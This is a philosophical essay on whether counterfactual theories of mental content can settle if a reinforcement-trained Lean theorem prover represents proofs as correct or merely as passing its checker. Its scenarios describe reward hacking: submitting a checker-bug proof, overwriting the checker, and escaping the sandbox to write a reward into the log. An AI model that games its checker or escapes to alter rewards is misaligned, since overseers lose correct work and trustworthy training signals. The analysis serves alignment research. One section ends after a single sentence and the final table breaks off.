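# "Is correct" or "passes the checker": whether counterfactuals can fix what a trained model represents

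## How passing and correctness can agree in training and still differ

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its answers. A scoring procedure assigns each answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. In mathematics and programming, the scoring procedure is often a program, called a checker for short, such as a proof checker that accepts or rejects a proof, or a test suite that runs code and compares the results with the right ones. A checker can grade millions of answers that no group of people would have time to read.

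A model trained this way may end up with an internal state that marks an answer as finished, and with a goal that its work serves. Either could be about whether the answer is correct, meaning that it meets the specification, or about whether the checker accepts it. If every answer that passed during training was also correct, the training history fits both readings. The readings differ only in situations that training never reached, such as when a fault in the checker lets a wrong answer through, or when a model interferes with the checker instead of solving the problem. Some philosophical theories of what makes a mental state about one thing and not another appeal to what would have happened in situations that never arose. The question is whether such appeals can settle what a trained model's states are about.

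### Training against a proof checker

Proof checkers are the clearest example, and much recent work uses one called Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can verify. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how Lean works and describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system. A Lean proof is a data structure, the proof term, that encodes the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion. People and models usually build it with small programs called tactics, each of which advances the argument by a step. A core program, the kernel, then verifies that the finished term is a valid construction. AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal problems and learned from whether each attempt in Lean ended in a proof, a disproof or a timeout.

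In *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), ByteDance's researchers gave their prover a reward of 1 for a complete proof that the Lean compiler verified and −1 for anything else. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes this kind of yes-or-no signal as typical for theorem proving, and a survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), reports that the developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 used only such a signal. The method in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses a finer signal. Lean marks the sound steps of an attempt and the earliest step that fails, so the training algorithm can credit the good part of a bad proof. Those marks also come from Lean, so the training algorithm still receives no separate information about whether the proof is correct.

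A checker can also verify a valid proof of the wrong statement, which is a different failure from accepting an invalid proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is trivially false, because it allows all three numbers to be zero. Of the 290 results that OpenAI had recently released with Lean code, around 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem. The two failures are separable because, as Hubert and colleagues point out, an unfaithful translation of a problem is still a valid formal problem to prove or disprove. From here on, this report assumes that the formal statement is always the right one, so the only remaining gap is between a valid proof and a proof that the checker accepts.

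### Ten million submissions

Suppose a model that proves theorems makes 10⁷ submissions during training. The checker rejects no correct proof in that time, but it has a fault that would make it accept one wrong proof, the "bug proof". (Any others are too unlikely to affect the calculation.) Each submission has a 1 in 10¹² chance of being the bug proof, so the expected number of appearances in the whole of training is 10⁷ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻⁵. About one in 100,000 such training runs would contain it. The numbers are invented, but wrong proofs of this kind do occur. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, as Lean's chief architect de Moura reported in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

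In a run where the bug proof never turns up, the fault has no effect at all on the finished model. In the simplest version of the method, each update to the model's parameters θ has the form

Δθ = α · Σᵢ r(yᵢ) · ∇ log π(yᵢ)

where the yᵢ are the answers submitted in that round, r(yᵢ) is the reward for each, π(yᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to that answer, ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and α sets the size of the step. The reward rule enters the sum only through its values for answers that the model did submit. Now put a perfect checker in place of the faulty one and keep the same random draws. Every r(yᵢ) in the first round stays as it was, so the first update is the same, so the model submits the same answers in the second round, and so on to the end. The two runs produce the same model down to the last parameter. Nothing inside it could carry a trace of which checker it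 had. Across all 100,000 runs the fault does leave a mark, because in the odd run the bug proof earns a reward, but that is a fact about other models.

Four cases show how correctness and the several kinds of passing can differ. In the ordinary case, the model submits a valid proof, the checker accepts it, and the training log records a reward. In the bug case, the model submits the bug proof, and the unmodified checker accepts it. In the tampering case, the model overwrites the checker with a program that accepts everything, then submits an invalid proof that the original checker would have rejected. In the escape case, the model gets out of its sandbox, the closed environment its developers meant it to work in, reaches the machine that keeps the training log, and enters a reward for an invalid proof that no program has accepted.

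| Case | Correct | Accepted by the original checker | Accepted by whatever now stands in its place | Reward recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bug | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Tampering | no | no | yes | yes |
| Escape | no | no | no | yes |

"Passes the checker" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean acceptance by the original program, acceptance by the program now in its place, or a reward in the log. A model whose goal was acceptance by the original checker would benefit from the bug proof but not from overwriting the checker, while a model whose goal was a recorded reward could benefit from both. Real episodes may not fit these rows neatly. For example, a model that altered the stored verdict without touching the program would produce the pattern of the escape row while still inside its sandbox.

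Unlike tampering and escape, the bug also makes correctness and acceptance differ without any change to the set-up. The checker as it stands would accept the bug proof, whether or not anybody ever submits it, and a developer who knew the proof could demonstrate the fault in minutes. As long as the original program is in place and the log records whatever it returns, the three kinds of passing agree on every text, including the bug proof. They differ only if someone, or the model, alters the set-up, as in tampering and escape, and there are indefinitely many ways to alter it.

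### What it is for a state to be about something

In philosophy, the content of a mental state is what the state is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* counts as content whatever a person thinks, believes, desires or hopes for. Whether a state is mistaken depends on its content. The encyclopedia's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing about and sees it as a cat. This is a mistake because the state's content is *cat*. If the content had been *cat or windblown paper*, there would have been no mistake. Many philosophers hold that a state can represent something only if it could also misrepresent.

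The same choice arises for the model. Suppose it has a state, "done", that turns on when it treats a proof as finished, and that "done" is on when it submits the bug proof. If the state represents the proof as *correct*, the model has made an error. If it represents the proof as *accepted by the original checker*, the state is accurate, though the developers wish it were about something else.

Training cannot distinguish between these because the four properties in the table are coextensive within training, meaning they are true of exactly the same things. In the standard example, the same animals have hearts and kidneys, as far as anyone knows, but having a heart is a different property from having kidneys. Coextension is always relative to a range of cases. Correctness and acceptance by the original checker are coextensive over the ten million submissions, but not over all the texts that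 somebody might submit.

In a familiar version of this difficulty, dogs set off a certain state in someone, and a fox in poor light sometimes sets it off too. The state might mean *dog*, in which case the fox causes an error, or *dog or fox*, in which case there is no error. The trained model's case is harder in one respect, because the fox did appear, so the candidate contents disagree about an actual event. The bug proof, tampering and escape never occurred in training, so the candidate contents can disagree only about events that did not happen.

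### Unreached cases as possible worlds

Counterfactuals are statements about what would happen if things were otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes their use in theories of how a state carries information. On such a theory, a tree's rings carry information about its age because the rings would have been different had the age been different. Philosophers usually use possible worlds to say when a counterfactual is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis (1941–2001)* introduces possible worlds as ways the world could have been, which would include one where Lean was never invented and one where the model submits the bug proof on its first day.

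Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, ranked possible worlds by their overall similarity to ours. "If A were so, C would be so" is true when some world with both A and C is more similar to the actual world than any world with A and without C. Lewis specified the kind of similarity he meant in response to an objection. If President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button while all the machinery was working, there would surely have been a nuclear holocaust. Yet a world where the signal fails in the wire and life goes on looks much more like ours than a world in ruins.

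Lewis replied that closeness between worlds should be judged by a ranked set of criteria rather than by everyday resemblance. The first priority is to avoid large, widespread violations of the actual laws of nature, the second is to keep as much of history as possible exactly the same, and the third is to avoid even small violations. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. The nearest world in which Nixon presses the button therefore matches ours perfectly until just before he presses it. It then diverges through a "tiny miracle", such as a few extra neurons firing, and follows the ordinary laws to the disaster. Stopping the signal would require another miracle and would gain only a rough resemblance to our world.

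The same treatment works for the model. If it had submitted the bug proof on a given day, the log would have recorded a reward, and this claim is about as secure as any counterfactual. The nearest worlds where it submits the proof share our world's whole history of training up to that day. A small difference in the random draw then leads the model to write the bug proof, the checker runs as usual, and the log records a reward. A world where a chance hardware failure makes the checker reject the proof is further from ours, because it adds a difference that the supposition doesn't require.

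Lewis insisted that similarity between worlds shifts with context, and he arrived at his ranking by starting from counterfactuals that people already accept and looking for weights that would produce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a kind of curve-fitting and judges the resulting weights not general enough. The ranking also determines what would happen if A only after somebody has supplied A. It picks out one group of worlds for "if the model had submitted the bug proof" and another for "if the model had overwritten the checker", but a theory of content has to determine which of these suppositions bears on the content of "done".

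### Suppositions that could not be true

The seemingly most direct test of whether "done" is about correctness relies on an impossible supposition. We would take a valid proof from training, suppose that it were invalid with everything else unchanged, and ask whether the state would still have come on. But the rules of the logic determine whether a given text is a valid proof of a given statement, just as arithmetic determines the sum of 5 and 7, so the same text could not have been an invalid proof of the same statement.

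On Lewis's account, a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent (the "if" part) is automatically true, because no possible world could make it false. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles*, quotes Lewis's remark on such cases: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!" So "if this valid proof were invalid, the model would have judged it done" and "if this valid proof were invalid, the model would not have judged it done" are both true. Because this holds for every model, these counterfactuals are useless for testing what a particular model represents.

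Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, defend the common-sense position that some of these conditionals are true and others false. This is a serious view, and perhaps no longer a minority one. Its defenders usually add impossible worlds to the possible ones. They must then explain when one impossible world is closer to ours than another, which, as Kocurek observes, many find more mysterious than similarity between possible worlds. An example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson illustrates the difficulty. Suppose someone answers 11 to the question "5 + 7 = ?". "If 5 + 7 were 13, that answer would have been right" sounds false. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps 0 would be 1, so a score of no right answers would be a score of one. Williamson's opponents reply that ordinary arithmetic need not hold under such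 a supposition.

The same dispute arises if we suppose that a valid proof is invalid. We would have to decide whether the rule of inference on its twelfth line fails everywhere or only there, and whether the checker, which applies that rule, still accepts the proof. There is no agreed way to decide, and a theory of content would be better if it didn't depend on the answers.

Even a supposition about a program can be impossible, depending on what one holds fixed. Kocurek reports a case in which a student writes a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. Suppose that it printed the word. If one holds fixed that the program works properly, arithmetic would have to be inconsistent, which everyone trusts is impossible. If one allows that the machine might malfunction, the supposition doesn't require anything impossible.

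Useful counterfactuals about the model therefore vary something that could have been different, such as the proof or the checker. We can ask whether "done" would have come on if the model had written the bug proof instead of the valid one, or whether it would have come on for the same text if a different program had been the checker.

### When the verdict arrives

The answers depend a good deal on how the model works. *Seed-Prover 1.5* sorts theorem provers by how often they interact with Lean. A whole-proof model reasons at length and writes out the complete proof, which Lean checks once at the end. A step-level model such as AlphaProof sends Lean one tactic at a time. ByteDance's prover falls between the two, submitting lemmas (intermediate results) as it goes and keeping each one that compiles. In the researchers' tests, it was limited to 28 tool calls.

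In a whole-proof model, "done" can activate before the checker has given a verdict on the current proof. Features of the text trigger it, and the checker has influenced it only through past updates, so replacing the checker at the moment of submission would not change the state. In a model that runs the checker as it works, the checker's message is probably one of the causes of the state. If the checker were replaced with one that accepts everything, "done" may well activate for a worthless proof. The counterfactual "if a program that accepts everything had replaced the checker, 'done' would have activated for this invalid proof" can therefore be false of the first model and true of the second, even if both earned all their rewards for correct proofs.

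When a person sees a dog, the dog causes an image on the retina, which causes a thought. The image is the proximal (nearer) cause of the thought and the dog is the distal cause, and theories of content have to explain why the thought is about the dog. For a model that runs the checker, the message "accepted" is in roughly the same position as the retinal image. This parallel with vision fails for a whole-proof model, because acceptance comes after the state and so cannot cause it on that occasion. The same is true of more detailed rewards, such as the step-by-step marks in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, which go to the training algorithm once the attempt is over.

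If the checker is run during the work, passing and correctness agree throughout training only if they agree on every call, not just on the final submissions. With ten calls in each of 10⁷ attempts, and the same 1 in 10¹² chance of the bug proof appearing on each call, the expected number of appearances rises from 0.00001 to 0.0001, which is still far too small to matter.

### Beliefs, goals and the two questions

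"Done" is a belief-like state that can be true or false of the proof in hand. A goal is more like a desire, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the usual distinction that beliefs are true or false while desires are satisfied or not. The content of a goal determines what would satisfy it. In the bug case, the outcome satisfies a goal of getting rewards but not a goal of producing correct proofs. The two kinds of state could also differ in content within a single model. If "done" was about correctness but the goal driving the work was about reward, the model would accurately track which proofs were valid and still submit an invalid one whenever that would earn a reward.

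Behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of the model's goal than one might hope. Suppose the model does submit the bug proof. It may have the goal of correctness and falsely believe that the proof is valid, or it may have the goal of acceptance and correctly believe that the proof will pass the checker. The submission and the reward are the same in both cases, so an observer can't infer the goal without knowing something about the belief, or the belief without knowing something about the goal.

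The candidate contents differ on any possible-worlds account. Such accounts, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* explains, represent a property by the set of possible individuals that have it and a proposition by a set of possible worlds. In a world where the model submits the bug proof, "the submitted proof is correct" is false and "the original checker accepts the submitted proof" is true. Worlds with tampering and escape separate the remaining candidates. This works only because the content concerns whichever proof the model has submitted. For one particular valid proof, "this text is valid" and "this exact program, running without error, accepts this text" are both true in every possible world, so an account that uses only possible worlds would treat them as the same proposition.

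The other question is whether anything about the model gives it one of these contents rather than another. The difference between "is correct" and "passes the checker" does not show that the model represents either. A perfect checker would have produced the same parameters from the same ten million submissions, so if something fixes the content, it must be more than the record of which answers earned a reward.

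## Content from successful action (success semantics)

According to success semantics, a belief gets its content from the behaviour it would cause. The content is the condition under which that behaviour fulfils the agent's desires. Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in 1927 with the example of a chicken that refuses to eat a certain kind of caterpillar after some unpleasant experiences. Refusing is useful if the caterpillars are poisonous, and otherwise it wastes a meal. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, quotes Ramsey's suggestion that a belief that p might be "any set of actions for whose utility p is a necessary and sufficient condition".

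The theory deals well with the case of someone who mistakes a fox for a dog. Suppose the person's mental state leads them to whistle and hold out a biscuit. This tends to work with dogs and fail with foxes, so the state means *dog* and is mistaken when a fox causes it, however often that happens. The theory also explains why the thought is about the dog rather than the retinal image, since offering a biscuit fails when the image is present but no dog is.

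More importantly for a trained model, success conditions extend to situations that have never come up. A chicken that has never met a harmless lookalike would still lose a meal by refusing to eat one. Similarly, the theory can include what would happen if the model submitted the bug proof, even though it never did.

The theory also fits the way we explain success, as when we say that someone caught a train because they knew when it left. Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that if success defines content, content is too close to success to explain it. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* argues the reverse, that content can explain success only if the theory of content ties it to success.

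### Contents that shift together

In papers of 1990 and 1991, Jamie Whyte developed Ramsey's remark into a general theory of beliefs and desires. *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions* (Chandler 2006) sets out its principles. The belief principle is that a belief's truth condition is whatever would be enough for the action it causes, when combined with any desire, to fulfil that desire. The desire principle is that a desire's fulfilment condition is whatever the actions it causes are guaranteed to bring about if the beliefs behind them are true.

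People rarely act on a single belief. Someone who goes to the kitchen for cookies may rely on one belief about which cupboard holds them and another about which room that cupboard is in. Whyte therefore applied the belief principle to the whole set of beliefs behind an action. The content of one belief is what all the sets containing it have in common, much as several equations can fix the value of one unknown.

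Suppose that "done" and the model's goal together cause it to submit a proof. If the goal is to submit a correct proof, submitting fulfils it exactly when the proof is correct, so "done" means that the proof is correct. The desire principle then yields the goal we assumed, because submitting when "done" is true guarantees a correct proof. If we instead assume that the goal is acceptance, submitting fulfils it exactly when the checker accepts the proof, so "done" means that the checker will accept it, and the desire principle again yields the goal we assumed.

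The table applies three such pairs of contents to the four cases, assuming that "done" is on in each. In each cell, the first entry is about the belief and the second is about the desire.

| Case | Believes it correct, wants correctness | Believes the original checker will accept it, wants that | Believes a reward will be recorded, wants that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | true, fulfilled | true, fulfilled | true, fulfilled |
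| Bug | false, unfulfilled | true, fulfilled | true, fulfilled |
| Tampering | false, unfulfilled | false, unfulfilled | true, fulfilled |
| Escape | false, unfulfilled | false, unfulfilled | true, fulfilled |

In every cell, the belief is true exactly when the outcome fulfils the desire, so no column violates either principle. Reading the content as acceptance by whatever program is now in place would also satisfy both principles. Moving from one column to another changes the belief and the desire together, and the principles constrain only the relation between them.

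The correctness reading can also explain tampering, but it needs an extra belief. A model that wanted correct proofs would have a reason to overwrite the checker if it believed that the checker was broken and was rejecting good work. That belief would be false, so this failure would still come from a false belief. The extra belief makes the reading less simple, but the principles don't prohibit it.

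The principles even allow us to interpret the model as believing that its proof has an even number of characters and wanting proofs like that. That belief would be false about half the time, so we could exclude this reading by preferring contents that make most of the model's beliefs true. But this preference doesn't help us choose between correctness and acceptance within training, where both readings make "done" true of every accepted proof. If we extended it to the unreached cases, we would choose reward, since that column contains no errors. For the same reason, we would choose *dog or fox* over *dog*.

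Success semantics does rule out some mismatched pairs of belief and desire. If the model believed that the checker would accept its proof but wanted the proof to be correct, then in the bug case its belief would be true and its desire unfulfilled. The opposite mismatch, where it believes that the proof is correct but wants a reward, is harder to exclude. The checker in the running example accepts every correct proof, so a true belief leads to a reward. In the bug case a false belief also leads to a reward, but Whyte allowed that false beliefs sometimes lead to success by luck. Chandler points out that true beliefs are sometimes enough to bring about much more than the agent cares about. If "done" means that the proof is correct, submitting it guarantees correctness, acceptance and a reward, and the desire principle doesn't determine which of these the model wanted.

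### Reward as a basic desire

Whyte recognised that the two principles are circular, since each takes its contents from the other. The theory needed some desires whose content came from elsewhere, and Whyte called these basic desires. A basic desire is for whatever would end the desire in a way that reinforces the behaviour that led there. In Chandler's example, someone who wants chocolate goes to the fridge and gets some. The chocolate ends the desire and makes another trip to the fridge more likely next time. Sour milk might also end a desire for food, but it would not reinforce the behaviour of drinking it, so it is not what the desire is for.

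The principle seems to fit reinforcement learning well. Each update follows the recorded reward, so it would reinforce submitting the bug proof. It would also reinforce overwriting the checker or entering a false reward in the log, if the algorithm treated those actions as part of the attempt. Of the four kinds of passing and correctness, only the recorded reward is present in all four cases, so the principle seems to break the tie in favour of reward. Strictly, it favours the number the training algorithm receives, because if a fault changed the reward between the log and the algorithm, the update would follow the changed number.

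The other half of the principle, about making the desire go away, fits less well. In Whyte's cases, one event both removes the desire and reinforces the behaviour. A whole-proof model's attempt ends when it submits, as does whatever state was driving the attempt, whether the log then records a 1 or a −1. The reward reinforces the behaviour but doesn't remove the desire. In a model that runs Lean as it works, the message "accepted" may end the search, and the reward arrives afterwards.

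Reinforcement also usually stops before people start using a model, because developers commonly release it with fixed parameters. Whyte's principle is about what *would* reinforce, so it doesn't require any actual reinforcement, but for a fixed model we have to suppose that training resumes. The update would reinforce the bug proof if the developers restarted the old run, but probably not if they had mathematicians check every answer. The model's parameters are the same under both suppositions, and the principle gives no reason to choose one over the other.

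### Genuine and imitation cherries

Whyte had already found that the basic-desire principle gives wrong answers for people. Suppose someone wants to eat genuine cherries, believing them to be healthier, but can't tell them from imitation ones. Eating the imitations removes the desire and makes this person more likely to return to the same seller, so the principle implies that the desire was for *genuine or imitation cherries*. The principle can also miss cases where a desire is fulfilled. If somebody slips cherries into your bag without your noticing, that fulfils a desire to possess cherries without reinforcing anything you did.

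For the model, the bug proof is like the imitation cherry, and a valid proof whose reward is lost in a computer crash would be like the cherries in the bag.

Whyte's repair was to ask what would satisfy the desire under normal conditions. Whyte proposed that an outcome counts only if it would keep removing the desire and reinforcing the behaviour no matter how much the agent's perception improved. Someone who could taste the difference would no longer be satisfied by imitation cherries, so the desire is for genuine ones. Defining "normal" as "usual" would fail because a person could be fooled most of the time, and defining it as "such that only the right thing satisfies the desire" would assume the answer.

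Reinforcement would not change if the model could distinguish the bug proof from a real one. When a person recognises a fake cherry, that can affect whether eating it reinforces anything. The training update, however, depends on the logged reward, so it would make submitting the bug proof more likely even if the model had distinguished it from a real proof. A repair meant to exclude imitations would therefore fail to exclude the bug proof.

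The repair could still affect whether the bug proof removes the desire. A model that recognised the flaw might keep looking for a real proof, in which case the bug proof would not have removed its desire. Another might submit the proof anyway and stop. The bug proof passes both halves of the repaired test only for the second model, so only that model has a goal that the bug proof fulfils. The result for the first model favours correctness more than anything so far, but it depends on how the model would behave with an ability it may not have.

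Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that Whyte's repair is circular, because we can't say what counts as an improvement in perception without assuming what the agent wants. A defender could define an improvement without mentioning desires, as an ability to respond differently to more differences in the world. But this definition is too broad, because it includes the ability to perceive subatomic particles, and what would satisfy a person with that ability has no bearing on an ordinary desire for cherries. A new ability might also change the desire. Someone who used to like all cherries might, with a finer palate, come to want only those of a particular acidity.

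I find Hattiangadi's objection even more forceful for the model. <br>

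## Content from dependence between causal laws (asymmetric dependence)

Success semantics derives the content of "done" from the action it leads to, so the content always depends partly on what the model wants. Jerry Fodor's theory, asymmetric dependence, starts from what causes the state and makes no use of desires, so the belief and the goal can't shift together as they did under Whyte's principles. Fodor also held that people think in an inner language, where a belief and a desire can contain the same symbol. If "done" is a symbol of this kind, it has the same meaning in any goal that contains it.

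### The disjunction problem

On the crudest causal theory, a symbol means whatever reliably causes it. If foxes seen in poor light reliably cause someone to think "dog", then the symbol means "dog or fox in poor light", and applying it to such a fox is not a mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It affects every symbol, so on this theory no use of a symbol is ever wrong.

The problem also arises without error. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, points out that a thought about platypuses might lead to a thought about cows. The thinker's symbol still means *cow*, although no cow caused it. Fodor called this independence of meaning from causes robustness.

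One remedy is to look for a situation in which only the right thing can trigger the symbol, and Fred Dretske proposed the learning period. While a teacher makes sure that the pupil applies the symbol to real dogs, the symbol acquires the function of responding to dogs, and any later response to a fox is an error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor objected that a fox seen just before the lessons ended would also have triggered the symbol. We could equally say that the pupil had learned *dog or fox*. The problem is worse for the trained model, because the checker would have rewarded a bug proof submitted on the last day of training, whereas a teacher might have corrected it.

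### Three conditions

Fodor's own solution was to rank the causes. Foxes trigger the symbol only because dogs do, since people mistake foxes for dogs. Dogs would go on triggering it even if everyone learned to recognise a fox. In the formulation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a symbol "X" means X if:

1. it is a law that Xs cause "X"s;
2. where anything else causes "X"s, its doing so depends on Xs causing them, while Xs causing them does not depend on it;
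3. this dependence holds at a single time, and not just over the history of how someone learned the symbol.

Hilary Putnam, who criticised the theory in *A Theory of Reference*, compares its causal laws to the laws of geology, which hold other things being equal. "Cats cause 'cat' thoughts" means only that cats often cause such thoughts.

Fodor disliked explaining dependence through possible worlds but sometimes did so. For a symbol to mean "dog" on this account, there must be a world where only dogs trigger it, and that world must be nearer to ours than any world where other things trigger it and dogs don't. The psychological laws that hold in our world fail in such worlds. These worlds are not far-fetched for a trained model, because an engineer can break many of the links between things and symbols by editing a file.

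The third condition is meant to exclude cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, yet salivating doesn't mean *food*. The bell's effect depended on the food's effect while the dog was learning. Once the dog has learned, either effect can occur without the other, so the case fails the condition.

Fodor's 1990 version also requires that things other than Xs sometimes actually cause "X"s (Aydede 1997, *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*). This makes robustness part of the definition. Fodor offered all these conditions as sufficient for meaning, not necessary, so a symbol that fails them may still get a meaning in some other way.

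### Counterfactuals in place of history

A theory based on history can use only actual events, so it can't distinguish between two properties that always occurred together. Rønning (2008), in *Naturalizing Meaning*, sets out this objection as part of Fodor's case against theories based on selection history. Laws also cover cases that never arose, so different laws may still connect such properties to the symbol.

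Suppose that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson. The copy has no past, but Fodor accepted that, on his theory, it would have Davidson's thoughts, because it would have the same dispositions. Aydede quotes him as saying that "it's the counterfactuals that count for content". By this standard, a chance copy of the trained model's parameters would have whatever contents the model has, even though it was never trained.

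The difficulty is that only some counterfactuals seem to count toward what a word means. Fodor discussed a liquid, XYZ, that nobody could tell from water without a laboratory. He suggested in a footnote that what someone who has never met XYZ means by "water" depends on why they haven't met it. The word means only water if the nearest XYZ is too far away to reach in a lifetime, but it means *water or XYZ* if XYZ is close by and they have missed it by accident.

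A model misses the bug proof by accident, since writing it is very unlikely but nothing prevents it. By the footnote's standard, "done" would therefore mean *correct or the bug proof*, which in the running example covers exactly the texts that the original checker accepts. An escape is different if the sandbox really is sealed, because then something does prevent it. But the footnote doesn't specify how unlikely an event must be to count as out of reach. Aydede adds that the footnote's standard conflicts with Fodor's view of unicorns. Nobody can really meet a unicorn, but Fodor still wanted "unicorn" to mean *unicorn* because of what unicorns would cause if they existed.

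At one stage Fodor tried adding some history back by requiring that a symbol can mean a thing only if that thing has actually caused it. This would exclude the bug proof from the content of "done" in nearly every run. Boghossian objects that the requirement makes meaning depend on trace amounts. If our lakes contained tiny amounts of ABC, a substance humans could never tell from water, ABC would have caused some "water" thoughts, so the requirement would no longer exclude it. Yet it would still seem to be an impurity and not part of what "water" means. Similarly, in the one run in 100,000 where the bug proof appears, a single submission of it would end its exclusion. The requirement also does not exclude *accepted by the checker*, since acceptance occurred millions of times.

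### A model that sees the verdict

In a model that runs the checker as it works, a correct proof causes the checker to return the message "accepted", and that message turns "done" on. We can test for dependence by breaking one causal link at a time.

If someone replaced the checker with a program that accepts only invalid proofs, correct proofs would no longer turn "done" on, because they would no longer produce the message. The message would still turn "done" on. If instead the checker stayed the same but the model stopped responding to the message, neither acceptance nor correctness would turn "done" on, because correctness affects "done" only through the message. The law connecting correctness to "done" therefore depends on the law connecting acceptance to "done", but not the reverse, so by Fodor's second condition "done" means *accepted*.

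Fodor used this test to show that the word "smoke" doesn't mean *fire*. In Rønning's account of the argument, smoke would still prompt the word if fires stopped producing smoke, but fires would not prompt the word if smoke no longer prompted it. For the model, correctness corresponds to fire and acceptance by the checker corresponds to smoke.

The test also distinguishes between kinds of acceptance. Replacing the program breaks the link from the original checker's acceptance to "done", but whatever message the new program sends still turns the state on. The test therefore picks out as the content not the original checker's acceptance but that of the program now in its place, and then just the message, which someone could type in by hand. In the tampering case, "done" would be true. The recorded reward, which Whyte's theory of basic desires favoured, does badly on this test because it is logged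 after the state comes on, so it can't be among the state's causes on that occasion.

Critics had already raised this difficulty for people. Suppose dogs could affect someone's symbol only through a single pattern on the retina. Changing how dogs look would break the link from dogs to the symbol but not the link from the pattern to the symbol, whereas breaking the link from the pattern would break both. According to the theory, the symbol would then mean the retinal pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the assumption of a single pattern unrealistic, and it is for human vision, but the equivalent assumption is true of a model that learns about correctness from one message.

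### Fodor's replies about proximal causes

Fodor's main reply was that cows don't cause thoughts of cows through any single pattern or fixed list of patterns. Someone with enough background knowledge can recognise a cow from a smell, a glimpse or a footprint. The full list of patterns would never end, and Fodor held that a simple symbol can't mean an open-ended list. But the model does have the kind of closed list that Fodor said people lack, because the checker's verdict is one short message, or at most a few variants.

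The reply raises a problem even for people. Boghossian observes that if background beliefs let almost any glimpse cause the thought of a cow, they must also let almost any non-cow cause it. That makes it hard to describe, without mentioning anyone's beliefs, a situation in which only cows would cause the thought. Boghossian argues that asymmetric dependence implies that there is such a situation, because it requires a nearby world in which the symbol has a single kind of cause.

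Fodor's other reply relied on robustness. In a plain causal chain, everything that turns the symbol on must pass through the middle link, so only the middle link ever causes the symbol. The robustness requirement isn't met, so the symbol doesn't mean the middle link. If "done" comes on only when the message arrives, it doesn't mean *accepted* after all.

That rules out acceptance as the content without making correctness the content, since correctness still fails the second condition. It also means that whether the state has any content would depend on an occasional misfire. Suppose that "done" sometimes comes on before any message, because proofs of that shape have usually been accepted. If these early activations depend on the model's response to the message, then the state is robust again and means *accepted*. Rønning finds a related tension in Fodor's own examples, because the chain from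 fire through smoke to "smoke" seems to have the structure that Fodor elsewhere says produces no meaning. Fodor's example and his claim can be reconciled only if things other than smoke sometimes prompt the word.

Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, challenged Fodor's reasoning on this point, and their encyclopedia entry explains the problem when there are many patterns. No single pattern is fundamental, since a person who stopped responding to one doggish look would still respond to the others and to barking. Dogs aren't fundamental either, since each pattern would still trigger the symbol if dogs stopped producing them all. There is no law on which all the rest depend, so the theory gives the symbol no meaning. More channels would stop the model's state from meaning one particular message, but on this argument they wouldn't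 by themselves make it mean *correct*. The same question arises when several independent checkers are used.

### Two places to break a link

The theory may seem to do better if we compare correct proofs with the bug proof, instead of correctness with acceptance as in the test above. If someone repaired the checker, correct proofs would still turn "done" on but the bug proof would not. If the model stopped responding to the message, neither would. So the bug proof's effect seems to depend on the effect of correct proofs, but not the reverse, which would make "done" mean *correct* rather than *correct or the bug proof*.

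Robert Cummins found the flaw in this kind of argument in *Covariance II*, using shrews that people mistake for mice. Both animals trigger the symbol through a mousy look. We can always break either animal's link to the symbol in two places, between the animal and the look or between the look and the symbol. Breaking it after the look stops both animals from triggering the symbol. Breaking it before the look stops only that animal, whether it is a mouse or a shrew. The dependence appears asymmetric only if we break the mouse's link after the look and the shrew's link before it.

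The repaired-checker case has the same flaw. It breaks the link from the bug proof at the checker, but breaks the link from correct proofs at the message. If we instead broke the link from correct proofs at the checker, with a program that rejected them all but still accepted the bug proof, the bug proof would still turn "done" on even though correct proofs no longer did. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues more generally that the law meant to fix the content usually has some mechanism of its own, so one can remove that mechanism and leave the other laws intact.

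A defender could reply that repairing a fault is a smaller change than making a checker reject every good proof, so the worlds where the fault is repaired are nearer to the actual one. That may often be true, but it would depend on how someone wrote the checker. A fault deep in its design might be harder to repair than a crude filter on valid proofs would be to add. It would be odd if the meaning of the model's state depended on how hard the fault was to repair.

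### A model that judges before the verdict

A whole-proof model finishes its text before the checker runs, so correctness and acceptance can affect "done" only through features of the text, such as the way each step cites earlier ones. The table shows what happens to the links from correctness and acceptance to "done" when we break something. "Accepted" means accepted by whatever program is in place at that point.

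| Model | Change | Do correct proofs still turn "done" on? | Do accepted proofs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the verdict | The new checker accepts only invalid proofs | no | yes |
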